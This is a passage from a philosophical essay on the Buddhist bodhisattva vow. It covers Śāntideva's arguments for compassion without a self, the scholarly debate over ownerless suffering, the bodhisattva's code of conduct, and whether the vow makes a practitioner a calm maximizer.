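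Buddhists also debated whether some beings, called *icchantikas*, lack the capacity to awaken. Lusthaus doubts that many believed this. He thinks the idea of a being barred from nirvana forever comes from people attributing it to their opponents. In his view, an *icchantika* is someone incorrigible in this life who may learn better in a later one.

Estimates of time vary even more widely. Longchenpa gives figures of three, seven and thirty-three measureless aeons for the bodhisattva's own training. A measureless aeon is unimaginably long but finite, so the training does end. Asaṅga's delay also ends, but Śāntideva wishes to stay as long as space endures, which would be until the end of the universe. He admits that he has immeasurable faults to remove, his own and other people's, that removing a single one may take myriads of aeons, and that he cannot see that he has begun (7.33–34).

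The good that the vow seeks for beings could hardly be more complete. Śāntideva argues that if wishing to relieve people of a headache brings boundless merit, wishing to end all their suffering and give them infinite good qualities must bring far more (1.21–22). He contrasts a donor who rudely gives a few people a meal that lasts them half a day with the bodhisattva, who wants every being to have the happiness of a buddha. Most beings, he adds, have never wished this even for themselves. The vow also includes smaller goods. Śāntideva asks to be the doctor, the medicine and the nurse for the sick, and when he invites the world to buddhahood, he offers it ordinary happiness in the meantime (3.33). Relieving a headache is therefore part of the bodhisattva's work, even though it frees nobody from rebirth.

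### The code and the rule against giving up

A bodhisattva also accepts rules, and their classic statement is the chapter on right conduct in the *Bodhisattvabhūmi*, which tradition ascribes to Asaṅga. Zimmermann (2013), in *The Chapter on Right Conduct in the Bodhisattvabhūmi*, describes three kinds of right conduct: disciplining oneself, gathering good qualities and benefiting beings. Self-discipline includes the ordinary Buddhist precepts. The other two go beyond prohibitions, so a bodhisattva can break the code by failing to act. 84000, a project that translates the Tibetan canon, summarizes a sutra with the same emphasis. In it, the Buddha answers a question about the bodhisattva's discipline with a long list of attitudes and practices, especially generosity and diligence.

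The gravest offences are "defeats" (*pārājika*). As The Daily Enlightenment's *Four Ways Bodhisattvas Lose Bodhicitta* (2016) explains, the term comes from the monastic code, where it covers the four offences that lead to a monk's expulsion. Asaṅga also lists four for the bodhisattva, but they are quite different from the monk's:

- praising oneself and belittling others out of greed for gain or honor
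- refusing, out of stinginess, to give goods or teaching to people who need them
- hurting others in anger and rejecting their apologies
- repudiating the Mahāyāna teachings and promoting a counterfeit of them

A monk's defeats concern sex, theft, killing and false claims to spiritual attainment. A bodhisattva's mostly concern the temptations of someone already devoted to good works, such as wanting to be the most admired helper or keeping the teaching for a favored few. Asaṅga also allows a bodhisattva to take the vow again after a defeat, whereas a monk who incurs one cannot be ordained again in that life.

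Study Buddhism's *Secondary Bodhisattva Vows* counts forty-six faults in the Tibetan tradition that are less serious than the defeats. It groups them by whether they damage one of the six perfections (generosity, ethical self-discipline, patience, perseverance, concentration and wisdom) or the work of benefiting others. Committing one does not end the vow. Failing to nurse the sick is one such fault, but Asaṅga excuses a bodhisattva who is ill himself or has sent someone capable in his place. The code therefore does not treat every moment of not helping as an offence, even though the vow's aim has no limit.

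Tibetan Buddhists combine Asaṅga's defeats with others from a sutra in a list of eighteen root downfalls. Lion's Roar Dharma Center's *The Eighteen Root Downfalls* explains that most of them break the vow completely only when four other factors are present. In the usual account, the person sees nothing wrong in the act, is glad of it, has no wish to stop and feels no shame. Abandoning the resolve or holding perverted views breaks the vow completely even without these factors.

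Śāntideva defends this rule in the fourth chapter of *A Guide to the Bodhisattva Way of Life* (translated by Vesna and Alan Wallace, 1997). According to Tricycle's *The Mind of Enlightenment*, a commentary on the book, the first three chapters arouse the resolve, the fourth stabilizes it and the rest increase it. His first argument is about promises. People who planned to give away a trifle and then kept it are said to become hungry ghosts, and someone who has loudly invited the whole world to the highest happiness and then withdraws the invitation has deceived everyone (4.4–6). He also argues that because destroying one being's well-being is ruinous, impairing the welfare of beings throughout space must be the heaviest downfall of all (4.8–10). Gyaltsap Je, a Tibetan commentator quoted in Tsadra Foundation's *Bodhicaryāvatāra · Verse 4.8*, explains the harm more modestly, as a weakening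 of the bodhisattva's motivation to help all beings.

Neither argument is conclusive. Most of these beings never heard the invitation, so they can hardly have relied on it. And a person who abandons an aim he had no prospect of achieving may deprive others of very little. Gyaltsap's version is easier to accept, because a person who gives up on everyone probably will do less for the people he could have helped. His version supports keeping the resolve because of its effect on the person who holds it.

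Śāntideva also has to explain why this promise is not open to reconsideration when others are. He allows that it is proper to think again about something undertaken rashly (4.2), but says that the buddhas have examined the vow and so has he, to the best of his ability. Yet later in the same chapter he admits that he promised to free beings everywhere from their afflictions when he had not freed even himself, and that he spoke as if he were "a bit insane" (4.41–42). He concludes that he must never stop fighting his own afflictions, not that the vow was rash. His argument therefore depends mostly on the buddhas' judgment, and it gives a reader who does not trust that judgment little reason to treat the vow as irrevocable.

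In practice, Śāntideva expects people to waver. Someone who keeps lapsing and then recovering the resolve is slow to advance (4.11), but still advances. Śāntideva even mentions people whom the Buddha liberates although they have forsaken the resolve, and says only an omniscient being understands how this happens (4.7).

### Goal, promise, policy or character

Buddhists speak of the vow in at least four ways, which lead to different judgments of the same life. For example, a nun might take the vow at twenty, teach and nurse people for sixty years, and die without having brought anyone to awakening.

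If the vow is a goal, the bodhisattva has failed so far, because she aimed to free every being. Śāntideva speaks of it this way when he describes the infinite realms of beings and the complete happiness he wants for them. The argument about deceiving one's guests treats the vow as a promise, which she has kept because she never withdrew it and it had no deadline. A goal and a promise also differ in what would release her. If other bodhisattvas freed everyone while she slept, her goal would be achieved without her help, but she might still feel that she owed her guests something.

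As a policy, the vow is a way of making decisions. In Tricycle, the Japanese Zen teacher Kosho Uchiyama calls it the direction in which a person lives. He says most people react to their desires, while a bodhisattva "lives by vow" but remains an ordinary human being. The nun has followed the policy if she acted in keeping with it each time someone came to her for help. She did not need to know how many beings there are. Chanting the vow every day makes sense because people forget policies.

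The last possibility is that the vow forms the character of the person who takes it. 500 Yojanas' *Hsuan Hua and the Four Vast Vows* quotes the Chinese master Hsuan Hua on a version in which one vows to save the living beings of one's own nature and to cut off the afflictions of one's own nature. He warns people not to tell others to get rid of their afflictions when their task is to watch themselves. Śāntideva argues more carefully for looking inward. He says the perfection of generosity must be a state of mind, the intention to give everything away to everyone, including any reward for giving it. If it meant ridding the world of poverty, the buddhas of the past could not have perfected it, because the world is still poor (5.9–10). He compares looking inward to covering the soles of one's feet with leather when there is not enough leather to cover the earth.

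This last argument makes the vow bearable, but it could also make it empty, since a person might perfect the intention to give and leave the hungry unfed. Śāntideva avoids that conclusion because he is defining a quality a bodhisattva needs to become a buddha, and he still wants to become one so that beings will in fact be free. He also tells the bodhisattva to do only what benefits beings, directly or indirectly (5.101). His book therefore supports all four readings, and he moves between them as needed, describing the goal to arouse enthusiasm and pointing to the state of mind to prevent despair.

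### Effort without attachment to results

Śāntideva explains how to work for such an aim in his chapters on patience and zeal. His verses survive in several versions. In the introduction to his translation, *Engaging in Bodhisattva Behavior* (2004), Alexander Berzin mentions one manuscript with about 210 fewer verses than the standard Tibetan text, and he thinks it is currently impossible to decide which version is authentic. It is therefore safer to rely on the general argument than on the exact wording of a line.

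Śāntideva's argument begins with frustration, by which he means the dejection a person feels when something unwanted happens or something wanted does not. Anger feeds on this frustration (6.7), so he asks what use frustration is, whether or not there is a remedy (6.10). If there is a remedy, a person should apply it. If there is none, being miserable adds a further harm to the one that has already happened.

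One objection is that people often do not know whether a remedy exists, and distress keeps them looking. A mother who felt no distress about her child's illness might stop after the third doctor. Śāntideva could answer that concern for the child is enough to make her look for a fourth, and that dejection is more likely to make her give up. This empirical claim is probably true of some people and false of others. Śāntideva opposes the kind of unhappiness that turns into anger or resignation, but he does not rule out painful feelings as motivation. He asks why his heart does not burst at the thought of his faults (7.34), and he tells the practitioner to burn with remorse at every lapse and ask how to prevent the next one (7.72).

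Near the end of the chapter on patience, Śāntideva writes that the compassionate ones cannot be happy while beings are in pain, just as a person whose body is on fire takes no pleasure in the senses (6.123). This is hard to reconcile with the next chapter, where he says that a bodhisattva's mind is joyful because of wisdom, and asks what could afflict someone who stays in the cycle of rebirth for the sake of others (7.28). In the first passage he is arguing that nobody can please the buddhas with offerings while harming the beings they love, and in the second he is encouraging beginners who fear that the path will be miserable, but these different purposes do not remove the conflict. The most plausible reconciliation is that a bodhisattva is deeply troubled by other people's pain but not overwhelmed by it, though Śāntideva doesn't say this explicitly in either passage.

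Śāntideva defines zeal as enthusiasm for virtue. Its opposites include sloth, clinging to what is reprehensible, and self-contempt (7.2). He traces sloth partly to apathy about the miseries of the cycle of rebirth, so he would not mistake indifference for non-attachment. Against self-contempt, he cites the Buddha's statement that even gadflies and worms have reached awakening through effort. He advises a person who fears having to sacrifice his limbs to start by giving away vegetables, and to give his body only when he can think of it as he now thinks of a vegetable (7.25–26).

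Four powers support zeal: aspiration, steadfastness, joy and letting go (7.31). Śāntideva calls aspiration the root of all virtues (7.40), and his Sanskrit word for it, *chanda*, also means wholesome desire. People strengthen it by thinking about the consequences of their actions, including the torments in hell that he describes at length. By Payutto's test, someone who helps others in order to stay out of hell has a desire that still refers to a self. Śāntideva seems to accept such mixed motives at the start, much as the Buddha did with Nanda and the nymphs.

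As part of steadfastness, Śāntideva advises people to examine whether they have the means for a task before beginning it, and not to begin if they lack them, because it is better not to start than to start and turn back (7.47). Giving up becomes a habit, and it takes time that could have gone to completing something else. The limitless vow itself would fail this examination, as he half admits when he remarks on being a bit insane, so he evidently means the advice for the particular projects through which a person carries out the vow.

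He then recommends a kind of pride (7.49–59). The bodhisattva should think "I alone should do it", because other people, overcome by their afflictions, cannot secure even their own good. He should not stand by while someone else does menial work, and if pride stops him from doing it himself, he should get rid of the pride. Śāntideva uses one Sanskrit word, *māna*, for both the approved attitude and the fault. The Wallaces translate the first as "self-confidence" and the second as "pride". Śāntideva plays on the ambiguity by arguing that people ruled by pride are not really proud, since a proud person would never submit to an enemy, and pride is an enemy. One purpose of the approved kind is to keep small setbacks from stopping a person. Even a crow behaves like a *garuḍa*, the giant bird of Indian myth, when it finds a dead snake, and a weak mind likewise invites trouble (7.52).

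Someone with the fault compares himself with other people and wants to come out ahead, while someone with the approved attitude compares a task with his own ability and accepts the responsibility. The approved attitude still carries a risk, because a person who believes other people are incapable of managing their own good may stop listening to them. Śāntideva provides a partial safeguard two chapters earlier, where he tells the bodhisattva to accept advice respectfully and always be the pupil of everyone (5.74). But he does not mention this rule when he praises self-confidence, and a reader who read only the verses on pride could easily become overbearing.

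Joy makes the bodhisattva less dependent on results. People usually act to be happy, and the happiness may or may not come. Someone who enjoys the action itself already has what he wanted (7.63). Śāntideva says that such a person should be insatiable, like a gambler intent on the game, and should plunge from one task into the next like an elephant scorched by the midday sun plunging into a lake. This sounds like craving, which is never satisfied. He recognizes this and contrasts sensual pleasures, which are like honey on a razor's edge, with merit, which does no harm however much of it one has (7.64). His defense works only if the enjoyment really comes from doing good. A volunteer, for example, can become attached to the excitement of rescuing people and begin to resent weeks when no one needs help.

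The verse on letting go restrains the appetite somewhat. When strength begins to fail, one should put the task down in order to resume it later, and when a task is well done, one should leave it (7.66). Stopping is part of the effort here, just as caring for the body is a means of serving others. Śāntideva allows the bodhisattva to rest from any particular task, but never from the resolve.

### Equanimity and indifference

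Equanimity makes it possible to stop without despair or neglect. In the *Visuddhimagga*, Buddhaghosa places it last among the four attitudes towards living beings that Payutto also lists, and defines it as neutrality. A person who has it sees beings as equal, without resenting some or favoring others. It arises from reflecting that beings own their deeds, and that their happiness and freedom from suffering depend on their own choices.

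Each of the four attitudes has a far enemy, which is its opposite, and a near enemy, which resembles it. The far enemies of equanimity are greed and resentment, and its near enemy is indifference that comes from not understanding the situation. Buddhaghosa says that people confuse equanimity with indifference because both involve ignoring faults and virtues. An equanimous nurse treats a rude patient and a charming one alike because she sees that both are in pain, while an indifferent nurse does so because she isn't paying attention to either. Buddhaghosa also says that the far enemy of compassion is cruelty, that its near enemy is a worldly kind of grief, and that compassion fails when it produces sorrow.

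The order of training gives some protection against counterfeit equanimity. Buddhaghosa holds that a meditator can reach full equanimity only through the earlier attitudes, so a person who never cared about anyone's happiness cannot start with neutrality. He also attributes all four attitudes to bodhisattvas, who he says put other beings before themselves and, through equanimity, expect nothing in return. Although Buddhaghosa belonged to the Theravāda, his description would fit well in Śāntideva's book. Śāntideva wants to remain compassionate and undistressed when people make incompatible demands, remembering that their afflictions make them behave that way (5.56).

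The reflection on deeds is nevertheless easy to abuse. A teacher can use "They own their deeds" to remember that he cannot learn a lesson for his pupil, but he can also use it as an excuse for not preparing the lesson. Someone who has vowed to free all beings can teach, protect and encourage them, but they must do part of the work themselves. The reflection limits his responsibility to his own part and does not justify doing less than that.

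### When the work fails

Suppose Leela, an engineer, spends six years in a river delta where people drink from ponds that carry cholera. She persuades forty villages to sink wells, and cholera deaths fall. Then a laboratory reports arsenic in most of the wells.

If Leela has come to crave success, she sees the wells as hers and takes the report as an attack on her. She asks for a second test and then a third, while people keep drinking the water. Once she can no longer deny the result, she blames the villagers for choosing bad sites. She then decides that her six years of work were worthless and goes home, so the person who knows most about the wells is not there to help close them. Her denial and her despair both come from her need to be the woman who saved the delta.

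Without the craving, she still feels remorse for not asking a geologist at the beginning, and Śāntideva would want her to. She tells the villages that day and has the bad wells painted red. She works on what can be fixed with filters or deeper wells, and does not spend her nights going over the irreversible harm to people who have been drinking arsenic for years. Before promising filters to all forty villages, she finds out how many she can pay for. She takes water samples herself when nobody else will, although the work is dull. After several months she is tired enough to mislabel bottles, so she hands the sampling to a colleague for three weeks and then comes back. If the money runs out, she will grieve for the villages she could not reach and look for other work that gives people clean water.

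A second engineer on the project takes the news as calmly as Leela does. He says that the villagers agreed to the wells and that everyone has to live with the results of their own choices. A visitor on the day of the report might have admired both for their equanimity, but a week later only Leela has been out with the red paint.

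## Compassion without belief in a self

Mahāyāna authors claim that people care more about others once they see through the self. This is surprising, because someone who thinks that people do not exist in the way they appear to could use that as an excuse to ignore their troubles. The *Diamond Sutra* states the claim in a startling form. In it, the Buddha tells the monk Subhūti that a bodhisattva should resolve to bring every kind of being to nirvana, whether born from an egg, a womb or moisture, with a body or without one. Yet when the bodhisattva has liberated beings beyond number, he says, "truly no sentient beings have been liberated" (translation by Lapis Lazuli Texts). He explains that anyone who has a notion of a self, a person, a being or a life is not a bodhisattva.

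Madhyamaka readers avoid a contradiction by distinguishing two kinds of truth. Conventional truth is what people can truly say using convenient concepts such as "person" and "chariot". Ultimate truth is what would remain true however closely one analyzed things. Conventionally, the bodhisattva frees a great many beings, but ultimately there was never a being with a nature of its own that could go from bondage to freedom. In a translator's note in *Diamond Sutra*, Sraddhapa similarly explains that a bodhisattva does not perceive a living being as something that exists independently of causes and conditions. The bodhisattva can still perceive the being and tell whether it is hungry. This explanation uses the vocabulary of later texts, but without something like it a bodhisattva could hardly begin the work the sutra gives him.

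The sutra goes on to say that a bodhisattva should give without resting on anything, including what he can see, hear or touch. Later authors took this to mean giving with no fixed notion of a giver, a gift or a receiver. The seventh-century Madhyamaka philosopher Candrakīrti wrote in his *Introduction to the Middle Way* that generosity is a transcendent perfection when it is empty of all three, and only a worldly one when the donor is attached to them.

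Suppose a man pays his neighbor's hospital bill. If he thinks of himself as the giver, he will notice when she forgets to thank him. If he still thinks of the money as his, he will mind when she buys a new television. If he can only see her as a person in need, he may feel let down when she gets a better job than his. He could have paid the bill without any of these thoughts, and he would then be more willing to pay another.

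### Compassion that wears out

The *Vimalakīrti Sutra* adds that a bodhisattva without this insight will not keep going. In 84000's *The Teaching of Vimalakīrti*, the householder Vimalakīrti appears to fall sick, and the Buddha's disciples each decline to visit him because his questions have unsettled them before. Only the bodhisattva Mañjuśrī agrees to go. When Mañjuśrī asks about the illness, Vimalakīrti replies, in Wisdom Library's *Vimalakīrti Sutra*, that the illness of bodhisattvas comes from great compassion. He compares himself to parents who fall ill when their only child does and recover when the child recovers.

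Vimalakīrti then warns that compassion bound up with attached views makes a bodhisattva weary of being reborn, while a bodhisattva without such views can be reborn again and again without tiring. He adds that someone who is tied up cannot untie anyone else. A bodhisattva who tires of rebirth will leave the cycle early and abandon the vow.

This psychological prediction is plausible, though limited. A counselor who needs a particular client to recover, because she sees him as hers to save, will probably burn out sooner than a colleague who does the same work without that need. But people also burn out from having too many clients, and a change of view will not fix that. Vimalakīrti's example does not settle whether unattached compassion hurts, because the sutra presents his illness as a way to attract visitors he can teach.

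In a later chapter, Vimalakīrti tells Mañjuśrī to see beings as like the tracks of birds in the sky, the child of a barren woman or fire without smoke. In the text on Wisdom Library, Mañjuśrī then asks how a bodhisattva who sees beings this way can practice sympathy. Vimalakīrti answers that the bodhisattva should resolve to teach them this truth. His answer makes sense if belief in a self is what keeps beings suffering, because someone who has lost that belief knows something they need to learn. It gives less guidance on how to help a being who needs a doctor.

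Candrakīrti relates insight to compassion more systematically. He opens the *Introduction to the Middle Way* by praising compassion rather than the buddhas, on the ground that compassion produces buddhas. It is like the seed of a crop, the water that makes it grow and the ripening that lets people eat it. He then distinguishes three forms:

- **Compassion that takes beings as its object.** The compassionate person sees that thoughts of "I" and "mine" carry beings up and down through one life after another, as helplessly as buckets on a waterwheel.
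- **Compassion that takes phenomena as its object.** The compassionate person also sees that beings are momentary processes, changing as quickly as the moon's reflection in rippling water.
- **Compassion without an object.** The compassionate person sees that beings have no nature of their own, just as the reflection is not a moon.

Tibetan commentators in the tradition of Tsongkhapa explain that all three kinds of compassion are directed at suffering beings but differ in how the compassionate person understands those beings. Someone whose compassion is "without an object" therefore still notices others. A mother watching her son cry in a nightmare can know that there is no tiger and still want to comfort him, and she is better placed to help than someone who believes in the tiger. The comparison fits Candrakīrti's idea only partly, because the boy is real in a way the tiger is not, whereas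 Madhyamaka applies the same analysis to the boy.

### The argument from ownerless suffering

Candrakīrti describes how compassion and insight fit together, but he does not show that a person who denies the self has to be compassionate. Śāntideva seems to argue that such a person does in the *Bodhicaryāvatāra* (8.90–103). "The Śāntideva Passage" (Priest, Garfield and Jenkins 2014), a chapter in *Moonpaths*, a book on ethics by a group of scholars called the Cowherds, translates and analyzes the verses.

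Śāntideva begins with the thought that everyone is alike in wanting happiness and disliking suffering. He asks what is so special about him that he defends himself and not others (8.96). An opponent can reply that other people's suffering does not hurt him. The central argument (8.101–103) tries to take this reply away:

1. A person is a series of events and a collection of parts, and no series or collection is real in itself.
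2. So there is no one to whom suffering could belong, and all suffering is ownerless.
3. Suffering is to be removed simply because it is suffering. Nobody disputes this.
4. If suffering has no owner, "it is mine" cannot be a reason to remove one suffering and leave another.
5. So if any suffering is to be removed, all of it is, and no one has reason to favor their own.

The Indian commentator Prajñākaramati illustrates the first premise with a line of ants and an army, which are nothing beyond their members, just as a chariot is nothing beyond its parts.

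Śāntideva may not have written these verses. The chapter on meditation has about 58 verses in the oldest known version of his book and 186 in the standard text. According to Priest and colleagues, Chiko Ishida found that a reviser moved verses 90–99 from the chapter on effort and added almost all of verses 100–113. Paul Harrison has suggested that Śāntideva revised the book himself, but Akira Saitō doubts that he would have made such clumsy additions to his own masterpiece.

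The two layers support compassion in different ways. In the older verses, the world is like one body whose parts look after each other, and a bodhisattva learns to identify with other people. The reviser treats identifying with anyone as the mistake. In *Did Śāntideva Destroy the Bodhisattva Path?*, Wetlesen (2002) objects that critics of Śāntideva assume a person must be a separate individual, and he prefers to think of a self that includes others. That idea fits the older verses quite well but not the verses on ownerless suffering, which leave no self to enlarge.

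### The hand, the foot and the hangover

Śāntideva offers two shorter arguments before the central one. In one, he points out that the hand protects the foot although the foot's pain does not hurt the hand (8.99), and asks why one person should not protect another. Priest and colleagues reply that hands and feet belong to a single working body. People in a crowd do not obviously form such a unit, and each seems to have their own interests.

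The other argument concerns the future. People protect themselves against pain in a future life, although that pain does not hurt them now. Śāntideva calls it a vain fantasy to think "that is me then", because one person dies and another is born (8.97–98). If I may care about that other person, I may care about the people around me too. But as Priest and colleagues point out, if I drink too much tonight, a later stage of my own series will have the hangover. I stand in no such causal relation to most other people, and this difference may be enough to justify prudence.

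In *Altruism and reality* (1998), the historian of Buddhism Paul Williams attacks both this argument and the one about ownerless suffering. He thinks the appeal to rebirth puts Śāntideva in a dilemma. If the person reborn is someone else, a selfish person can stop caring about future lives. But if the person reborn is me, as Buddhists usually say, I have a reason to care about that person that I don't have to care about my neighbor.

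Siderits (2000), in *The Reality of Altruism*, concedes that the verse is badly put, since Buddhists conventionally count the one who dies and the one who is reborn as the same person. But he thinks it makes a good point about where self-interest comes from. A small child who hears "You'll be sorry tomorrow" does not care about tomorrow's unfortunate child. Adults have to teach children to identify with the later stages of their own series, which they do because it prevents a lot of pain. Siderits sees bodhisattva training as continuing this education by teaching people to identify with suffering in other series as well.

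The comparison between caring about one's own future and caring about strangers is persuasive as evidence that people can learn to care about strangers, but less persuasive as an argument that they must. A child who never learns to care about tomorrow will later regret it, but an adult who never learns to care about strangers may never regret it.

### Persons real enough to be selfish about

Williams's main objection concerns the step from the second premise to the fourth. Buddhists deny an ultimate self but accept conventional persons, and selfishness requires only conventional persons. If Williams can tell himself apart from a man called Archibald, he can put himself first. He concludes that the argument works only if Śāntideva denies even conventional persons. That denial would be disastrous, because a bodhisattva who cannot distinguish one person from another does not know whom to help.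 In the subtitle of his longest essay on the subject, Williams says that Śāntideva "destroyed the Bodhisattva path".

Harris (2011), in *Does Anātman Rationally Entail Altruism?*, answers that Śāntideva need not deny conventional persons, whom he addresses on almost every page. Drawing on Barbra Clayton, Harris compares the verses to an argument against discrimination. An employer who hires only people from his home town can tell them apart from others, but he still has to show that the difference matters to the job. Likewise, the egoist can distinguish himself from Archibald, but Śāntideva asks him why the difference matters to the removal of pain. The egoist might have answered by appealing to a permanent self, but a merely conventional self gives him a weaker answer.

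Siderits treats the convention as a device that helps a series of events review and correct itself, and so prevent pain later in the series. It resembles a rule that each householder clears the snow from their own stretch of pavement. The rule gets most of the snow cleared, but it is no reason to leave an old neighbor snowed in.

Williams doubts that anyone can describe the device without already assuming persons. If my sneeze relieves me and startles you, why does the relief belong to my series of events and the surprise to yours? Siderits answers that people group events to include as many as possible while keeping the causal connections among them as close as possible. The sneeze, my nose and the relief keep affecting one another, but your ears stop interacting with them once you leave the room. According to Harris, Williams has also objected that Buddhists blame suffering on belief in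 persons, so they would not call that belief a device for reducing it. Harris thinks Siderits can answer this objection by distinguishing the harmless label "person" from the mistaken belief that the label names something lasting.

The idea of a pain without an owner is harder to defend. Williams holds that being in pain is a state of someone, so a pain with no subject makes no more sense than a limp with nobody limping. Siderits agrees that conventionally every pain belongs to someone, but he holds that ultimately there is a painful event and an awareness of it, and no person who has both. He also thinks Williams cannot claim both that pain is whatever plays a certain role in an organism and that pain is intrinsically hurtful, because the first claim makes the character of pain depend on the organism.

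Siderits's defense works only if pains are ultimately real and persons are not. Abhidharma scholars could accept that contrast, but Śāntideva and the rest of the Madhyamaka school hold that pains are as empty as persons. As Priest and colleagues observe, if we may disregard persons because they are only conventionally real, we may disregard pains for the same reason.

Both Siderits and Harris suggest that Śāntideva argued from premises his opponents accepted, and that he corrected those premises in the next chapter, on wisdom. That would explain why a Madhyamaka author used the argument, but it would not give a Madhyamaka reader who has read that chapter any reason to keep the conclusion.

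The fifteenth-century commentator Gyaltsap Je avoids the problem by reading the verses as an argument that needs no theory about which things are ultimately real. On this reading, suffering is bad and so gives people a reason to act. My own suffering could give me a special reason only if I differed from others in some way that matters morally, but everyone is alike in not wanting to suffer. Priest and colleagues object that this begs the question. If suffering is always somebody's, then calling it bad in itself already assumes that it is bad whoever has it, and an egoist will not accept that as a premise.

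Gyaltsap's argument still has some value for a reader who is not a thorough egoist. Most people already think a stranger's toothache is bad, and not just for the stranger. But they assume their own toothache counts for more, and it is fair to ask them why.

### Why remove a pain that belongs to nobody?

An opponent may accept that suffering has no owner and conclude that nobody need do anything about it. Śāntideva anticipates this objection in Tsadra Foundation's *Bodhicaryāvatāra · Verse 8.103*, where an objector asks why one should avoid sorrow at all. He answers that all beings agree on wanting to avoid it, and adds that if sorrow is not to be avoided, neither is one's own. He presumably expects nobody to accept that consequence.

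Harris thinks the appeal to agreement fails. People agree that suffering should be prevented, at least when helping is not too burdensome. They also agree that it is not wrong to put oneself first to some extent. Śāntideva uses not-self to undermine only the second belief. But when people say that suffering should be prevented, they are thinking of suffering that belongs to somebody, so not-self may undermine the first belief as well. Harris imagines a world in which suffering occurs only as flashes unconnected to any other mental events. He has no intuition about whether anyone ought to prevent them.

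He sums up the problem as a dilemma. The more Śāntideva plays down conventional persons, the less reason there seems to be to help any of them, but the more he relies on them, the more reason I have to favor the one who will conventionally be me. The connections within a series do not resolve the dilemma, because if they make a pain matter, then my connection to my own later pains seems to matter too.

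The world of flashes is the weakest part of Harris's case. The flashes are so unlike any suffering people know that having no intuition about them may prove little. A moment of terror seems bad to the mind in which it occurs, whether or not that mind has a future. But Harris needs only to show that Śāntideva has not justified his conclusion, and he seems to be right about that. The fact that suffering is terrible does not by itself imply that anyone must stop it, and denying the self does not supply the missing premise.

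The philosopher Derek Parfit, who also held that a person is nothing over and above connected physical and mental events, was more cautious than Śāntideva. Harris notes that Parfit thought a person who accepts this view could defensibly either keep or lose special concern for his own future. Susan Wolf objected that Parfit's account of what persons are has no consequences for how we should value them. Harris (2018) thinks her objection probably succeeds against Parfit and also applies to Śāntideva, but that Śāntideva can answer it with Buddhist claims about impermanence and suffering. Presumably a person gives up less by ceasing to favor himself if the pleasures he was protecting were bound to disappoint him anyway. This answer depends on the first noble truth as well as on not-self, so it will not persuade someone who finds his pleasures satisfying.

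### A delusion kept for the task

In the chapter on wisdom, an opponent asks for whom a bodhisattva feels compassion if no beings exist. Śāntideva answers that the compassion is for beings imagined through delusion, and that the bodhisattva accepts this delusion for the sake of the task (9.75). The opponent then asks whose task it is. Śāntideva grants the point and says that the effort also comes from delusion, but that one should not get rid of this delusion, because the aim is to relieve suffering (9.76). He does not accept belief in a self, because it makes suffering worse, and he prescribes meditation on the absence of a self to counter it (9.77).

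Śāntideva concedes a good deal in this reply, because he no longer derives the task from the way things ultimately are. The bodhisattva already has the task and keeps whatever concepts it requires, much as a doctor keeps talking about "the flu" while knowing that no two infections are the same. Śāntideva therefore does not give his opponent the reason they wanted for taking up the task.

Harris uses these verses to interpret the earlier ones. He thinks Śāntideva may have been teaching meditators when to switch from one reflection to another. Someone who notices that he is favoring himself should reflect that there is no self. If he then starts to feel indifferent, he should think of how beings suffer. The chapter on patience has the same pattern. An angry person should reflect that his enemy is as insubstantial as an apparition (6.31), and if he then wonders why he should bother to control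 his anger, he should recall that doing so ends suffering (6.32). This may work well as advice, but it would be cheating as a proof, since it uses the unreality of persons only when convenient.

In *The Metaphysical Basis of Śāntideva's Ethics*, Lele argues that Śāntideva uses claims about reality as premises, and disagrees with readers who think Buddhist ethics can do without metaphysics. Prajñākaramati also treated the verses as a formal argument, with reasons and possible fallacies. The disagreement may be smaller than it looks, because Buddhists meditate on arguments as well as on images, and a person can repeat an inconclusive argument until it changes how he sees people. In *What is it like to be a bodhisattva?*, Garfield reads Śāntideva's whole book as moral phenomenology, an account of how the world comes to look to someone on the path.

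Another worry, raised by Williams, is that people will find a helper aloof if he is moved only by the thought that ultimately there are no persons. *Two concepts of altruism* (2010) discusses a related complaint by Catholic critics of Buddhism, that real altruism needs real others and has to come from encountering them. Siderits tentatively replies that once the bodhisattva sees that pains are as empty as persons, he no longer regards impersonal pain as more real than the person in front of him, and can pay attention to that person as an individual. If so, accepting emptiness makes compassion warmer because it means giving up part of the argument from ownerless suffering.

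### What the argument leaves open

John Pettit, who also replied to Williams, argued that selfishness will disappear once a person loses the instinctive sense of "I" that he feels, for example, when someone insults him. Harris accepts that losing it removes the greatest obstacle to caring about others equally. But a person without that obstacle might instead be equally indifferent to everyone, so the care must have another source. For a bodhisattva, it comes from the resolve to awaken and from years of cultivating kindness. Insight into not-self then keeps him from favoring himself, his friends or his reputation. This claim is more modest than the claim that insight produces compassion, but it is easier to believe. It also fits Vimalakīrti's warning, which was addressed to bodhisattvas who were already compassionate.

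Śāntideva asks what restriction there could be on the suffering to be removed (8.102). He means a restriction on whose suffering counts. If his argument works, there is none. But the argument leaves open how much a person must do, when he may stop, and what he may do to one being for the good of another. Someone who accepts it could visit one sick neighbor a week or try to reorganize the world.

The silence about means is the more troubling of the two. A woman may choose a painful operation now to spare herself worse pain later. Śāntideva says that her later self is no more her than other people are, and he infers that she should care about their pain as well. But a surgeon could infer that if the boundary between her and her neighbor matters no more than the boundary between her present and her future, perhaps he may operate on her without asking, to spare the neighbor. Śāntideva does not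 draw this inference, and he addresses the verses to a practitioner deciding how to treat his own comfort. Yet his premises deny ownership to everyone, including the woman.

A Buddhist can argue that the surgeon must not operate by appealing to the precepts against harming others and taking what they have not given. He can also appeal to the conventional distinction between persons, which Śāntideva keeps. But Śāntideva keeps it in order to relieve suffering. If that is the only reason to keep it, it is unclear why the surgeon should respect the distinction when ignoring it would relieve more suffering.

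## Whether the vow is a maximizing goal

The surgeon who operates on an unwilling woman to spare her neighbor reasons as a maximizer, because he picks whatever he expects to relieve the most suffering. A critic of the bodhisattva ideal can argue that anyone who takes the vow seriously has to reason the same way:

1. The vow fixes an end, which is the freedom of every sentient being from suffering.
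2. That end has no limit.
3. Non-attachment changes how an agent feels about the end, but not how it ranks the actions open to it.
4. An agent that ranks actions by their progress towards an unlimited end is a maximizer.

If the premises are true, a bodhisattva is a calm maximizer. His calm is good for him, but it does not protect anyone who is in the way of his freeing as many beings as he can.

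### Objections to the premises

A reader can deny that the vow sets a goal by treating it as a promise or an ideal of character. The nun who taught and nursed for sixty years could keep her promise without comparing each day's work with the most she could have done. But if she had promised to do whatever would free the most beings, she would have to look for the maximum to keep her word. An ideal of character can also require maximizing, if the ideal person always does the most good. *On the Classification of Śāntideva's Ethics in the Bodhicaryāvatāra* (Harris 2015) describes both possibilities. The wording of the vow does not decide between them, since "I vow to free them" names a result without specifying how much a person must do or by what means.

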